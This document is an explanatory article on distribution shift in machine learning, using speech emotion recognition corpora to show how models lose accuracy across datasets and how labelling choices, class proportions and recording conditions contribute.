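# Why machine-learning models trained on one dataset fail on another

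## What does it mean for a model to fail on another dataset?

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, and returns a prediction about it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until its predictions agree with the labels on a collection of examples. Developers then test the model on examples from the same collection that they kept out of training. A model can do very well on this test but little better than guessing on a second dataset that another team collected for the same task.

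Speech emotion recognition is a good field in which to study this failure because its datasets are small and differ in known ways, and researchers have trained models on one and tested them on another since about 2010. Speech researchers call each dataset a corpus, meaning a set of labelled recordings that one team collected under one procedure. A model learns from the source corpus and is then used or tested on a different one, the target. A within-corpus test uses held-out data from the source, and a cross-corpus test uses data from the target.

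### Why the held-out score gives no warning

Write x for an input and y for its label. Statisticians treat each example as a draw from a joint distribution P(x, y), which says how often every combination of input and label turns up. The expected error of a model f on the source is then

$$R_S(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\,[\,\ell(f(x), y)\,]$$

where ℓ is a penalty, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average penalty on held-out examples estimates this quantity, provided that those examples are independent draws from the source distribution and played no part in training. The error on the target has the same form with P_T in place of P_S. But P_T enters nowhere into the held-out calculation, so a larger held-out set only gives a more precise estimate of the source error.

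Suppose that all the angry clips in a speech corpus, and no others, come from a room with a faint electrical hum. A model that detects the hum and a model that detects anger in the voice will both score 100% on held-out clips from that corpus, because the angry ones have the hum too. In a corpus recorded in a quiet room, the model that detects the hum is useless. A cue like the hum, which predicts the label in the training corpus but not in general, is called a shortcut.

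Researchers can make the held-out test harder, usually with a speaker-independent split, in which no speaker appears in both the training and the test data. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 speech emotion corpora in 15 languages, uses such a split unless a corpus has too few speakers or spreads its emotions too unevenly across them. A speaker-independent split stops a model from benefiting from familiar voices, but the training and test data still share a microphone, room, script and annotators.

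### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of source and target. To say what kind of difference, it helps to factor the joint distribution, which one can do in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reads the standard kinds of shift off these factors:

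- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The target has many more elderly speakers, but any given clip would get the same label in either corpus.
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. A complaints line records far more anger than a chat show does, but angry people sound alike on both.
- Concept shift: P(y | x) changes. One team labels a clip with the emotion the actor intended and another with the emotion listeners heard, so the same clip is "fear" in one corpus and "surprise" in the other.

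For concept shift, both that paper and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) also require P(x) to stay fixed. Two speech corpora rarely have the same P(x), so the looser definition in the list, which drops this requirement, is more useful here.

The listed categories overlap somewhat, because label shift also changes P(y | x). Suppose a clip is equally typical of anger and excitement. If the two emotions are equally common in a dataset, the probability that the clip is angry is one half. If excitement is nine times as common as anger, Bayes' rule gives a probability of one tenth. The best answer has changed even though nobody labels anything differently. Concept shift differs in that the labelling itself changes.

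Real pairs of corpora also tend to show several shifts at once. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that covariate shift and label shift are popular assumptions partly because they are easy to compute with, and notes the criticism that neither alone is enough for common adaptation tasks. The paper studies the shift that arises when one of these shifts follows the other. Even that combination does not cover the case where two teams label the same clip by different rules.

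It can also be unclear whether the labeling rules differ at all. If the source holds only studio speech and the target only podcasts, no input occurs in both, so the labels can't be compared on the same input. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that pointwise definitions of a change in P(y | x) don't work in this case. It instead pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, then compares the labels within each pair. The answer then depends on how the distance between two recordings is measured.

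### Speech emotion recognition and its corpora

A speech emotion recogniser takes a clip, typically a few seconds long, and predicts the emotion in it. Older systems first reduce the clip to measurements. *Domain Adversarial for Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (Abdelwahab and Busso, 2018) used a standard set of 6,373 numbers per sentence, which are statistics (range, standard deviation and so on) of 65 quantities such as pitch and energy. Newer systems usually feed the sound to a large pretrained speech network and train a small classifier on its output. Some now ask a language model that accepts audio to identify the emotion. Zhang and colleagues tested two open models of this kind without further training, and both scored below conventional supervised systems on all 30 corpora where a comparison was possible.

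Labels come in two forms: categories, such as anger or sadness, and numerical ratings of arousal (how calm or activated the speaker sounds), valence (how negative or positive) and dominance (how weak or in control). Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) had at least five people judge each clip in the largest corpus in the field, described in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*. The category with the most votes became the label, and the average score on a scale from 1 to 7 became the rating. The two forms carry different information. Cold anger and hot anger, for example, share a category but differ greatly in arousal. Both forms record judgments, which can differ between listeners. Agreement on the category was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which Busso and colleagues consider high for natural speech and eight categories.

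Corpora also differ in how they obtain emotional speech. In acted corpora, speakers perform emotions on request, which gives clear examples in balanced numbers. However, Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *EmoDB 2.0* that speakers who do not feel an emotion tend to overact it. Busso, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2017), in *MSP-IMPROV*, attribute this largely to having actors read isolated sentences without a partner or context, and much less to the use of actors. Natural recordings avoid the overacting, but their setting determines which emotions occur. For example, emotions tend to be negative in a television programme about relationship problems and positive in casual conversation. The labels usually change too. Most acted corpora in the VoxEmo collection record the emotion the actor intended, while the natural ones record what listeners perceived. Moving from acted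 to natural speech can therefore involve all three kinds of shift.

Eight corpora recur in the research:

- EMO-DB (German, acted): ten professional actors spoke ten everyday sentences in seven emotional states, in an anechoic chamber in Berlin. Burkhardt and colleagues count 817 recordings, of which the version in general use omits 281 that too few listeners recognised.
- SAVEE (British English, acted): four men read 480 sentences in seven emotional states. They were postgraduates and researchers at the University of Surrey, according to its speech and vision laboratory in CVSSP's *Corpus design*.
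- RAVDESS (North American English, acted): Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, had 24 professional actors speak the same two sentences in eight emotional tones, which gave 1,440 spoken clips.
- eNTERFACE (English, acted): Milner, Jalal and colleagues (2022), in *A cross-corpus study on speech emotion recognition*, count 1,287 clips of six emotions from 43 speakers of 14 nations, not all of them native speakers.
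- IEMOCAP (English, acted in dialogue): ten actors worked in pairs from scripts and improvised scenes, for about 12 hours in all. The University of Southern California, which made the corpus, supplies both categories and ratings.
- MSP-IMPROV (English, acted in dialogue): twelve theatre students improvised scenes that led one of them to say a fixed sentence in a happy, sad, angry or neutral situation. Abdelwahab and Busso give its size as 8,438 speaking turns, over nine hours.
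- MOSEI (English, natural): about 65 hours of YouTube video from more than 1,000 speakers. Milner and colleagues note that each clip has a grade from 0 to 3 for each of six emotions, so one clip can carry several.
- MSP-Podcast (English, natural): 409 hours of podcast speech from more than 3,641 speakers in the final release, with categories and ratings.

The same corpus name can refer to different data. Abdelwahab and Busso had 14,227 labelled sentences from MSP-Podcast in 2018, while the final release, in 2025, has 267,905. Users of IEMOCAP commonly keep only four emotion classes and merge excitement into happiness.

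MSP-Podcast is also not wholly independent of the older corpora. Busso and colleagues used existing emotion recognisers, some trained on IEMOCAP and MSP-IMPROV, to find emotional passages among millions of mostly neutral ones, and sent the high-ranking clips to raters. They combined more than 48 criteria so that no single recogniser would shape the corpus, but the selection may still favour the kinds of emotion that older systems can detect. If so, a model trained on IEMOCAP would probably score somewhat higher on MSP-Podcast than on arbitrary podcast speech.

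### How researchers score the predictions

For categories the usual score is unweighted average recall (UAR). With K classes, n_k test clips in class k, and c_k of those recognised correctly,

$$\mathrm{UAR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Chance-level unweighted average recall (UAR) is 1/K for K classes. On a test set of 90 neutral and 10 angry clips, a model that always predicts "neutral" is right 90% of the time, but its UAR is 50%, which is chance. The difference between accuracy and UAR matters in cross-corpus work because class proportions differ so much between corpora.

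Names for these scores vary. Milner and colleagues, for example, report an "unweighted accuracy" that treats each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question and counts every correct "no". With six equally common emotions, random guessing scores 72% on that measure, 50% on their "weighted accuracy" and 17% in UAR. A figure of 75% in the first column of their results is therefore close to what guessing would score.

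For ratings the usual score is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). If the predictions have mean m_p and standard deviation s_p, the true ratings have m_t and s_t, and r is the ordinary correlation between the two, then

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\,r\,s_p\,s_t}{(m_p-m_t)^2+s_p^2+s_t^2}$$

If predictions correlate perfectly with the truth and both have a standard deviation of 1, but every prediction is one point too high, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is 2 / (1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. When the correlation is positive, CCC can't exceed it, and equals it only if the predictions have the same mean and standard deviation as the truth.

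Abdelwahab and Busso predicted arousal on MSP-Podcast with networks trained on other corpora. The network trained on MSP-IMPROV ordered the clips slightly better than the one trained on IEMOCAP, with a correlation of 0.55 against 0.52, but its CCC was much lower, at 0.27 against 0.45. Much of its error was therefore in the level or spread of its ratings, which is a milder fault than confusing calm speech with excited speech.

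A low score on the target does not by itself show that transfer failed, since the target may be harder. Burkhardt and colleagues trained a classifier on six EMO-DB speakers, using only clips whose emotion most listeners recognised, and tested it on the other four. Its UAR was 0.89 on clips of the same kind and 0.83 when the test also included the ambiguous ones. The UAR of a classifier trained on all the clips fell almost as far, from 0.95 to 0.90, so most of the drop reflects how hard the ambiguous clips are, not the narrow selection of training clips. The fair comparison for a cross-corpus score is the score of a model trained on the target itself.

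### What a method may use from the target

Results are comparable only if the methods had the same access to the target corpus.

| Setting | What training may use from the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation (several sources), or a plain cross-corpus test (one source) | Nothing | Milner and colleagues train on three English corpora and test on a fourth |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Recordings without labels | Abdelwahab and Busso add unlabelled podcast speech to labelled IEMOCAP and MSP-IMPROV |
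| Supervised or semi-supervised adaptation | Some labelled recordings | Milner and colleagues continue training the same model on labelled clips from the fourth corpus |

In practice, experiments can use more target data than their setting nominally allows. Abdelwahab and Busso rescaled the measurements of each corpus separately to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their baseline, which nominally learned from the source alone, also used unlabelled target data. They also chose the number of shared layers in their adapted network by its score on a labelled validation set from the target. Someone without target labels would have had to guess that number, and with IEMOCAP as the source, the validation CCC for arousal ranged from 0.30 to 0.37 depending on it.

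## How much accuracy is lost when an emotion recogniser meets a new corpus?

The loss is the difference in accuracy between a recogniser trained on another corpus and one trained on the target corpus, when both are tested on the target. It should also be compared with chance, because a model can lose only the accuracy it had above that level. By these standards, most published losses are large, and some leave the recogniser barely above chance.

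### The early experiments

Shami and Verhelst (2007), in *An evaluation of the robustness of existing supervised machine learning approaches*, trained a classifier on one corpus and tested it on another with matching labels. One pair of corpora, Kismet and BabyEars, consists of American English speech to infants. In Kismet, three women express their intentions in a strong, acted way, while in BabyEars, six mothers and six fathers talk to their own children. The classifier had to distinguish approval, prohibition and bids for attention. When trained and tested on the same corpus, it scored 88.3% on Kismet and 65.4% on BabyEars. When trained on BabyEars, it got 54.4% of the Kismet clips right, compared with 34.9% for always giving the most common label. When trained on Kismet, it got 45.0% of the BabyEars clips right, barely above the 41.7% for the most common label.

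The other pair was EMO-DB, which is German, and a Danish acted corpus, which shared four emotions. Within-corpus accuracy was 80.7% on the German clips and 64.9% on the Danish ones, but cross-corpus accuracy was near the baseline in both directions. Shami and Verhelst also had an algorithm group the clips of both corpora by similarity, without using the labels. The German and Danish clips fell into almost entirely separate groups, so the measurements differed more by corpus than by emotion. For the two infant-speech corpora, clips with the same intention often fell into the same group.

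These losses somewhat overstate the effect of changing corpus. Shami and Verhelst split each corpus at random for the within-corpus test, so the same voices could appear in the training and test data. Part of the drop comes from testing on unfamiliar speakers and would also occur with new speakers recorded in the same studio.

In *Cross-Corpus Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, Schuller, Vlasenko and colleagues (2015) summarise a much larger experiment that they first published in 2010. They used six corpora in German, Danish and English, and 23 combinations of training and test data. The corpora have different sets of emotion labels, so the researchers kept only the emotions that the training and test corpora share, and tested every possible selection of two to six of them. With separate tests for arousal and valence, and four ways of normalising the data, this came to 1,820 results.

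On the three test corpora of acted or induced emotion (EMO-DB, eNTERFACE and a Danish corpus), mean unweighted average recall stayed well above chance. Even on these corpora, the error fell to about 20%, which the researchers thought might be tolerable in practice, only for certain two-emotion tasks. On SmartKom, which contains spontaneous German speech from people using a computer system, scores were only slightly above chance.

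It's hard to say how much of the SmartKom result is a transfer loss. Many of the recordings are noisy, and the annotators used more than the sound to label emotions, so some of those emotions may not be audible. On the other hand, the team rescaled the data separately for each speaker before computing the published scores. That requires unlabelled speech from every speaker in the target corpus, and a system without it would probably do worse.

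### Four English corpora and one network

The early studies changed language, emotions and recording style at the same time. Milner and colleagues removed some of these differences by using only adult English speech, the same six emotions and the same network across the corpora eNTERFACE, RAVDESS, IEMOCAP and MOSEI. The network's input is a clip's energy in 23 frequency bands over time, and it learns which moments to weight most. The amount of training speech still varied, from 0.6 hours for eNTERFACE to 13.7 hours for MOSEI.

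The more useful of their two yes-or-no measures is weighted accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. It averages the share of true yeses and the share of true noes that the model gets right. A model that always answers "no" therefore also scores 50%, whereas with six emotions it would score 83% on their unweighted accuracy.

The weighted accuracies, in per cent, are as follows, with within-corpus scores in bold:

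| Trained on | Tested on eNTERFACE | RAVDESS | IEMOCAP | MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE | **92.0** | 54.5 | 56.2 | 48.5 |
| RAVDESS | 54.4 | **75.0** | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| IEMOCAP | 51.2 | 56.2 | **64.1** | 49.4 |
| MOSEI | 61.2 | 52.0 | 54.4 | **52.8** |

The within-corpus scores average 71% and the cross-corpus scores 54%, so about five sixths of the accuracy above chance disappears.

For eNTERFACE and RAVDESS, where the six emotions are equally common, one can convert these figures into something more familiar. Suppose the network names one emotion per clip and is right for a share a of the clips. It then finds a share a of the true yeses, and each wrong answer also spoils one of the clip's five noes. The weighted accuracy is therefore

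$$\frac{1}{2}\left(a + 1 - \frac{1-a}{5}\right) = 0.4 + 0.6\,a$$

The network trained on eNTERFACE classified 87% of that corpus's clips correctly, while networks trained on other corpora classified 19% to 35% of them correctly. On RAVDESS, the network trained on the same corpus reached 58%, and those trained on other corpora reached 20% to 27%. Chance accuracy is 17%.

I would trust the RAVDESS comparison more.

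In eNTERFACE, every speaker says the same five sentences for a given emotion, so a network can score well by learning which sentences go with which emotion. Milner and colleagues accept that this repetition helped. RAVDESS uses the same two sentences for every emotion, so a network can't identify the emotion from the words.

The small loss on MOSEI, three or four points, does not show good transfer, because the network scored only 52.8% there even after training on MOSEI itself, which left almost no room for a drop. Milner and colleagues also chose which stage of training to keep by averaging results across the corpora, so even the cross-corpus scores benefited somewhat from target labels. They recovered much of the loss when they added labelled target clips to the training data.

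### Results since 2024

Large pretrained speech networks have raised scores both within and across corpora, but scores across corpora are still lower. In *EmoBox*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared ten such networks by training a small classifier on the output of each. Their cross-corpus test covers IEMOCAP, RAVDESS, SAVEE and MELD, a corpus of dialogue from a television series. Each test set has 240 clips, divided equally among anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

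Classifiers using features from Whisper, a network built to transcribe speech, did best, averaging 47% accuracy over the twelve pairs of training and test corpora. Those using features from the base version of wav2vec 2.0 did worst, averaging 28%. When trained and tested on RAVDESS, the Whisper classifiers reached 75% accuracy with eight emotions to choose from. When trained on the other three corpora, they got between 41% and 67% of RAVDESS clips right, even though the task was easier, with only four emotions to choose from.

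The EmoBox test sets are also probably easier than ordinary speech. Ma and colleagues kept only clips whose human label matched the output of an existing emotion recogniser, in order to remove labelling errors. This must also have removed many clips that were correctly labelled but hard to classify.

Osman, Kaplan and Nadeem (2024), in *SER Evals*, found a much steeper drop. They measured macro-F1, a score that reflects both missed clips and false alarms for each emotion, averaged over the emotions. Nine pretrained networks averaged 0.67 to 0.78 when trained and tested on the same corpus, and 0.13 to 0.20 when tested on a different one. The nine corpora in the cross-corpus test have six to eight classes each, so guessing would score roughly 0.13 to 0.17 if the classes were equally common. The within-corpus averages also include ten more corpora, some with only four or five emotions, but that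 difference can hardly explain a fall to near chance.

Osman and colleagues also corrected the models' outputs for the difference in class proportions between source and target, so differences in how often each emotion occurs explain little of the remaining loss in accuracy. Their test was harder than EmoBox in other ways, because it had more emotions, covered six languages and was not limited to clips that another recogniser found easy.

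The best recent figures come from *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), which covers five corpora and five emotions, so chance accuracy is about 20%. With features from TRILLsson, a network trained to capture how people speak rather than what they say, accuracy averaged 91% within corpora and 63% across them. With features from a much smaller version of Whisper than the one in EmoBox, it fell from 73% to 41%. The choice of features clearly affects accuracy, but both recognisers lost around 30 percentage points.

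Model size matters when comparing results. Vo, Hoang and Do (2026), in *SETEAB*, averaged 37.5% on EmoBox's twelve pairs, again with four emotions, well below Whisper's 47% from two years earlier. But they designed their network to need little computation, and it has about half a million parameters, against 635 million for the Whisper encoder. It beat two other small networks, which averaged 32% and 34%. The only large network in their comparison was wav2vec 2.0 base, which had the lowest cross-corpus average of the ten in EmoBox.

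Some reported losses are smaller. In *Cross-Corpus Validation of Speech Emotion Recognition in Urdu using Domain-Knowledge Acoustic Features*, Talpur and colleagues (2025) found that UAR was up to 13% higher within a corpus than across corpora. Keeping to one language may have helped, but the English results of Milner and colleagues show that a shared language does not guarantee a small loss.

### Does the direction matter, and which corpora make good sources?

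Phukan and colleagues tested every pair of corpora in both directions. Besides EMO-DB and RAVDESS, they used CREMA-D (English, 91 actors), AESDD (Greek, five actors) and MESD (Mexican Spanish, single words spoken by adults and children). These are the accuracies with TRILLsson features, in per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on CREMA-D | EMO-DB | RAVDESS | AESDD | MESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | **79.7** | 79.3 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 51.7 |
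| EMO-DB | 54.8 | **98.7** | 72.4 | 73.9 | 55.6 |
| RAVDESS | 62.2 | 80.0 | **96.4** | 58.8 | 54.0 |
| AESDD | 53.2 | 91.1 | 69.5 | 93.4 | 53.3 |
| MESD | 49.7 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 63.0 | **88.9** |

A model trained on CREMA-D and tested on EMO-DB scores 79.3%, while one trained on EMO-DB and tested on CREMA-D scores 54.8%. Most of that difference arises because EMO-DB is easier. A model trained and tested on EMO-DB scores 98.7%, compared with 79.7% for one trained and tested on CREMA-D. Training on the other corpus instead therefore lowers the score by 19 points on EMO-DB and 25 points on CREMA-D.

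For the infant-speech corpora, BabyEars and Kismet, which one is better to train on depends on how the loss is measured. Accuracy fell by 34 points when a model trained on BabyEars was tested on Kismet, and by 20 points in the other direction. But the model trained on BabyEars kept 37% of the achievable accuracy above the baseline, while the one trained on Kismet kept only 14%. The share kept seems the better guide for choosing a training corpus here, because the model trained on Kismet was almost useless on BabyEars.

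Shami and Verhelst suggested that BabyEars was the better source because it has both men and women, while Kismet has only women. Later results from Phukan and colleagues give little support to the idea that a variety of speakers helps. The average loss is 24 to 27 points for four of their five source corpora, and AESDD, with five actors, does as well as CREMA-D, with 91. The average loss for the fifth, MESD, is 37 points. MESD is also the hardest corpus to transfer to, perhaps because its recordings are single words, which have little of the rhythm and melody that carry emotion in a sentence.

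In EmoBox, classifiers using Whisper's features scored 67% when trained on SAVEE and tested on RAVDESS, and 50% in the opposite direction. Training on SAVEE gave the higher score for nine of the ten networks, even though SAVEE has only four speakers, all men. RAVDESS has 24 speakers but only two sentences, so variety in wording may matter more than variety in voices. The difference could also arise because the RAVDESS test clips are easier.

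A larger training corpus doesn't guarantee better results on a new one. Osman and colleagues found that BAUM, a Turkish corpus with 1,398 clips, was a much better source than MELD, with 12,924. In EmoBox, MELD was also the weakest source for recognisers using Whisper's features. Its labels may be too hard to learn, since recognisers do poorly on MELD even after training on it. But a hard corpus isn't always a poor source. MOSEI was just as hard for the network of Milner and colleagues, and it was their best source when testing on eNTERFACE.

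A shared language does not reliably keep the loss small. The smallest loss in the table, under 8 points, is from Greek to German. Accuracy fell by 24 points from CREMA-D to RAVDESS, although both are acted and in English.

### Does fairness between men and women carry over?

An average score can hide that accuracy falls mostly for one group of speakers. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) tested three existing methods for transferring emotion recognisers from MSP-Podcast to BIIC-Podcast, a similar collection of podcasts in Taiwanese Mandarin. They trained a separate recogniser for each of four emotions to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a clip is angry.

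For anger, the difference in unweighted average recall (UAR) between men and women was at most 3.3 points on the source corpus with any of the three methods, but 13 to 16 points on the target corpus. On the target, two methods did better on women and the third did better on men, so a developer with only the source results could not have predicted even which group would have the lower UAR.

Upadhyay and colleagues then added a standard fairness technique, which reweights the source data, to the most accurate of the three methods. They measured its effect with two metrics, on both of which 0 is perfectly fair. Statistical parity compares how often the model predicts "angry" for men and for women, and equal odds compares its true-positive and false-positive rates for the two groups.

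| Anger recogniser | Source, parity gap | Target, parity gap | Source, odds gap | Target, odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reweighting | 0.380 | 0.534 | 0.384 | 0.459 |
| With reweighting | 0.159 | 0.321 | 0.168 | 0.416 |

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not carry over to the target. That conclusion is too strong for statistical parity, where the gap shrank almost as much on the target as on the source. It fits equal odds much better, where the gap more than halved on the source but barely changed on the target. On both measures, the reweighted model was still at least twice as unfair on the target as on the source.

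A method that removes gender information from the features in both corpora was more successful, but it lowered overall UAR by 1 to 3 points. Training requires gender labels for the target speakers, but not emotion labels.

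## What differs between two corpora collected for the same task?

Some differences between corpora appear in the recordings, while others appear only in the labels. A classifier can detect differences in the recordings without any information about the task, and experiments with images show that this is easy.

### Recognising a dataset from a single example

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced a test called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve object-recognition collections to identify which collection an image came from. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Part of this accuracy comes from differences in subject matter, since some collections have more city streets and others more single objects. But when the classifier had only cropped pictures of cars from five collections,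 it still got 61% right, compared with 20% for guessing. Cars in one collection are mostly shown from the side, for example, and another collection has many racing cars.

Researchers later built much larger and more varied collections from the web. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with three of these, YFCC, CC and DataComp. After training on a million images from each, a modern network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4%.

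Researchers disagree about what the network detects. Liu and He suspected that it detects traces of image compression, so they added noise, blur or colour changes to all the images. Accuracy stayed above 75%, and they concluded that the network also uses what the images show. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) point to a trace that survives these changes. The collections differ in typical image size, and resizing every image to the same dimensions leaves marks that depend on the original size. They gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp.

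Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the real images by content, using features from a pretrained network and no dataset labels. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images, so they conclude that the collections differ little in content. I don't think this follows, because grouping splits images along their largest differences, such as people against landscapes, and can miss a smaller but consistent difference between collections. A simple classifier trained on the same features identified the correct collection for 67% of images. Image size and content probably both help distinguish the collections, in unknown proportions.

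Speech corpora are even easier to recognise. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) used five corpora in English, Mandarin and Italian, with all recordings converted to the same sampling rate and loudness. A simple classifier identified the corpus for 97.5% to 99.8% of speakers, depending on the features. Language can't explain all of this, because three of the corpora are in Mandarin and a classifier using only the language could be right for at most 70% of speakers.

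### Recordings, speakers and scripts

These experiments show that the input distribution, P(x), differs between datasets. They don't show whether the same input should get the same label in both, which distinguishes covariate shift from concept shift.

Differences in microphone, room and compression are the usual examples of covariate shift. *Curriculum Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition from Crowdsourced Labels* (2018) reports that MSP-Podcast includes only speech without noise, background music or telephone-quality sound, so the inputs from a telephone service would be unlike any in that corpus. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) allows a cleaner test of recording conditions than most pairs of corpora do, because its studio and Zoom recordings share one language and one set of emotions. Its makers held out the Zoom recordings from training to use as a test.

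Even a new microphone can change P(y | x), because the model's input is a set of measurements. Suppose loud clips in the source are usually angry, and speakers in the target sit closer to the microphone. A loudness that indicated anger in the source now occurs in ordinary talk, although no listener would label any voice differently. Rescaling the measurements can often undo this kind of change.

New speakers cause covariate shift if they express emotions the same way the old ones did. But if age or culture changes how frustration sounds, the same sound may need a different label. Labels may also differ between acted and natural speech. If actors exaggerate, a slightly raised voice may count as neutral in an acted corpus and angry in a natural one. Other corpora contain elicited emotion, where researchers provoke a real reaction. The MuSE corpus, for example, contains monologues by 28 students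 responding to emotional material.

The relation between words and emotion depends on a corpus's script. *Emotion Recognition in Low-Resource Settings* (2019) describes how actors in SAVEE read fifteen sentences for each emotion, twelve of which differ from one emotion to the next. The words therefore often identify the emotion, as they do in eNTERFACE, but the same words would be of little help in identifying emotion in another corpus.

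### Class proportions

Differences in class proportions cause label shift if each class sounds the same in both corpora. The proportions can depend on which part of a corpus researchers use. MSP-IMPROV includes natural conversation that is mostly neutral or happy, so *Real-time Speech Emotion Recognition Based on Syllable-Level Feature Extraction* (2022) left that conversation out of most experiments to keep the classes balanced.

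The share of speakers who count as depressed ranges from 11% to 52% across the depression corpora. Polak and colleagues calculated how much a model could gain from this difference alone. If each speaker's score is the share of depressed people in that speaker's corpus, the score uses nothing about the individual's voice. It still ranks a randomly chosen depressed speaker above a randomly chosen speaker without depression 69.7% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

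Researchers can correct for class proportions when only these have changed, but these corpora also define depression differently. Four use questionnaire cut-offs, though not all from the same questionnaire, and the Italian one uses clinical diagnosis. The same person could count as depressed in one corpus and healthy in another, a mismatch known as concept shift.

### Intended and perceived emotion

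Emotion labels have a similar problem, since most acted corpora record the emotion the speaker intended, while natural ones record the emotion listeners perceived. Comparing two corpora can't show how much this matters, because the speakers and recordings also differ. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a corpus with both kinds of label for the same audio. The corpus has 6,902 acted Italian clips, divided equally among seven emotions. Five listeners judged each clip.

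Only 66.4% of the individual judgments matched the intended emotion. The most common choice among the five listeners matched it for 79.1% of clips, with rates from 92% for neutral speech to 67% for fear.

The choice of label also changes how well a recogniser appears to work. The best classifier trained and tested on intended emotions had an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 0.825, compared with 0.746 for the best one trained and tested on the listeners' choices. However, the training labels made little difference when the test labels stayed the same. When tested on the listeners' choices, classifiers trained on intended emotions averaged a UAR of 0.739, and those trained on the listeners' choices 0.731. The listeners' choices are harder to predict, mainly where listeners disagree. Classifiers trained on these choices got 92% of the unanimous clips right, but only 48% of the clips where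 the vote was tied and a fixed rule picked the winner.

### Why unlabelled audio cannot reveal a change in labelling

The Italian corpus also shows why concept shift is so hard to repair. Two target corpora could contain exactly these recordings, one labelled with the intended emotion A and the other with the listeners' choice B. P(x) would be identical, so even a perfect "Name That Dataset" classifier could do no better than chance at telling them apart. An unsupervised adaptation method would receive the same unlabelled audio in both cases, so it would have no basis for choosing a different model f for each.

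Wherever A and B differ, f must be wrong about at least one of them. Therefore

$$P(f \neq A) + P(f \neq B) \;\ge\; P(A \neq B) = 0.209$$

and the error is at least 10.5% on one of the two corpora. More unlabelled recordings do not lower this limit, because they are equally likely under both ways of labelling. To find out which labels apply, a developer needs some labelled target clips or reliable information about how the target's makers labelled them.

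### The list of emotions, and what four common classes leave out

Raters can only choose from the emotions they are offered. In *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chou (2024) gives the example of an IEMOCAP clip that received two votes for frustration, two for anger and one for sadness. The usual procedure discards the clip because of the tie. If frustration had not been on the list, at least one of its two votes might well have gone to anger, and the clip would have become a training example of anger.

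To compare corpora with different lists of emotions, researchers often reduce the lists to anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. This can involve merging emotions, as when *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) merged "calm" in RAVDESS with "neutral". The merged class may then cover a wider range of voices than "neutral" does in another corpus, even though the names match.

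Dropping emotions makes the task easier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two published systems that had been tested on only four of EMO-DB's seven emotions, and reran them on all seven to compare them fairly with other systems. Going from four emotions to seven lowers chance accuracy from 25% to 14%.

Keeping only the four common classes would make the Italian corpus easier to classify. It would remove fear, surprise and disgust, which make up 43% of the clips. Listeners chose an emotion other than the intended one for about 1,446 clips, and 40% of these were confusions between fear and sadness, joy and surprise, or disgust and sadness. These confusions could no longer occur, because each involves one of the removed classes.

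Frightened people will still speak to a recogniser that has no class for fear, and it will have to assign their speech to another class. Torralba and Efros measured a similar effect in object detection. They trained each detector on one collection and tested it with background images from all six collections. Performance fell by about 20% for three of the collections, because the detectors mistook some of the unfamiliar backgrounds for the object.

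### How several votes become one label

Most corpora have several raters per clip, but a standard classifier needs one label. Under the majority rule, an emotion must receive more than half the votes. Under the plurality rule, it only needs more votes than any other emotion. Both rules discard clips without a winner. Chou calculated the share of clips lost:

| Corpus | Majority rule | Plurality rule |
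|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| IEMOCAP | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| CREMA-D | 35.8% | 8.6% |
| MSP-Podcast | 44.8% | 19.9% |

The rule for combining raters' labels can change P(y | x) even if the listeners stay the same. Suppose 60% of people hear a certain sound as angry and 40% hear it as sad. A single rater will label it "angry" 60% of the time, and a majority vote of five raters will do so 68% of the time. If researchers keep only clips on which all five raters agree, the label will be "angry" 88% of the time, because 0.6⁵ is much larger than 0.4⁵. A model trained on these unanimous clips would therefore be overconfident on a corpus labelled by single raters.

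The choice of filter also affects published transfer results. *Real-time Speech Emotion Recognition* varied how much agreement a clip from IEMOCAP or MSP-IMPROV needed to be included, and the cross-corpus UAR changed with the threshold. Two studies of the same pair of corpora can report different performance losses partly because they kept different clips.

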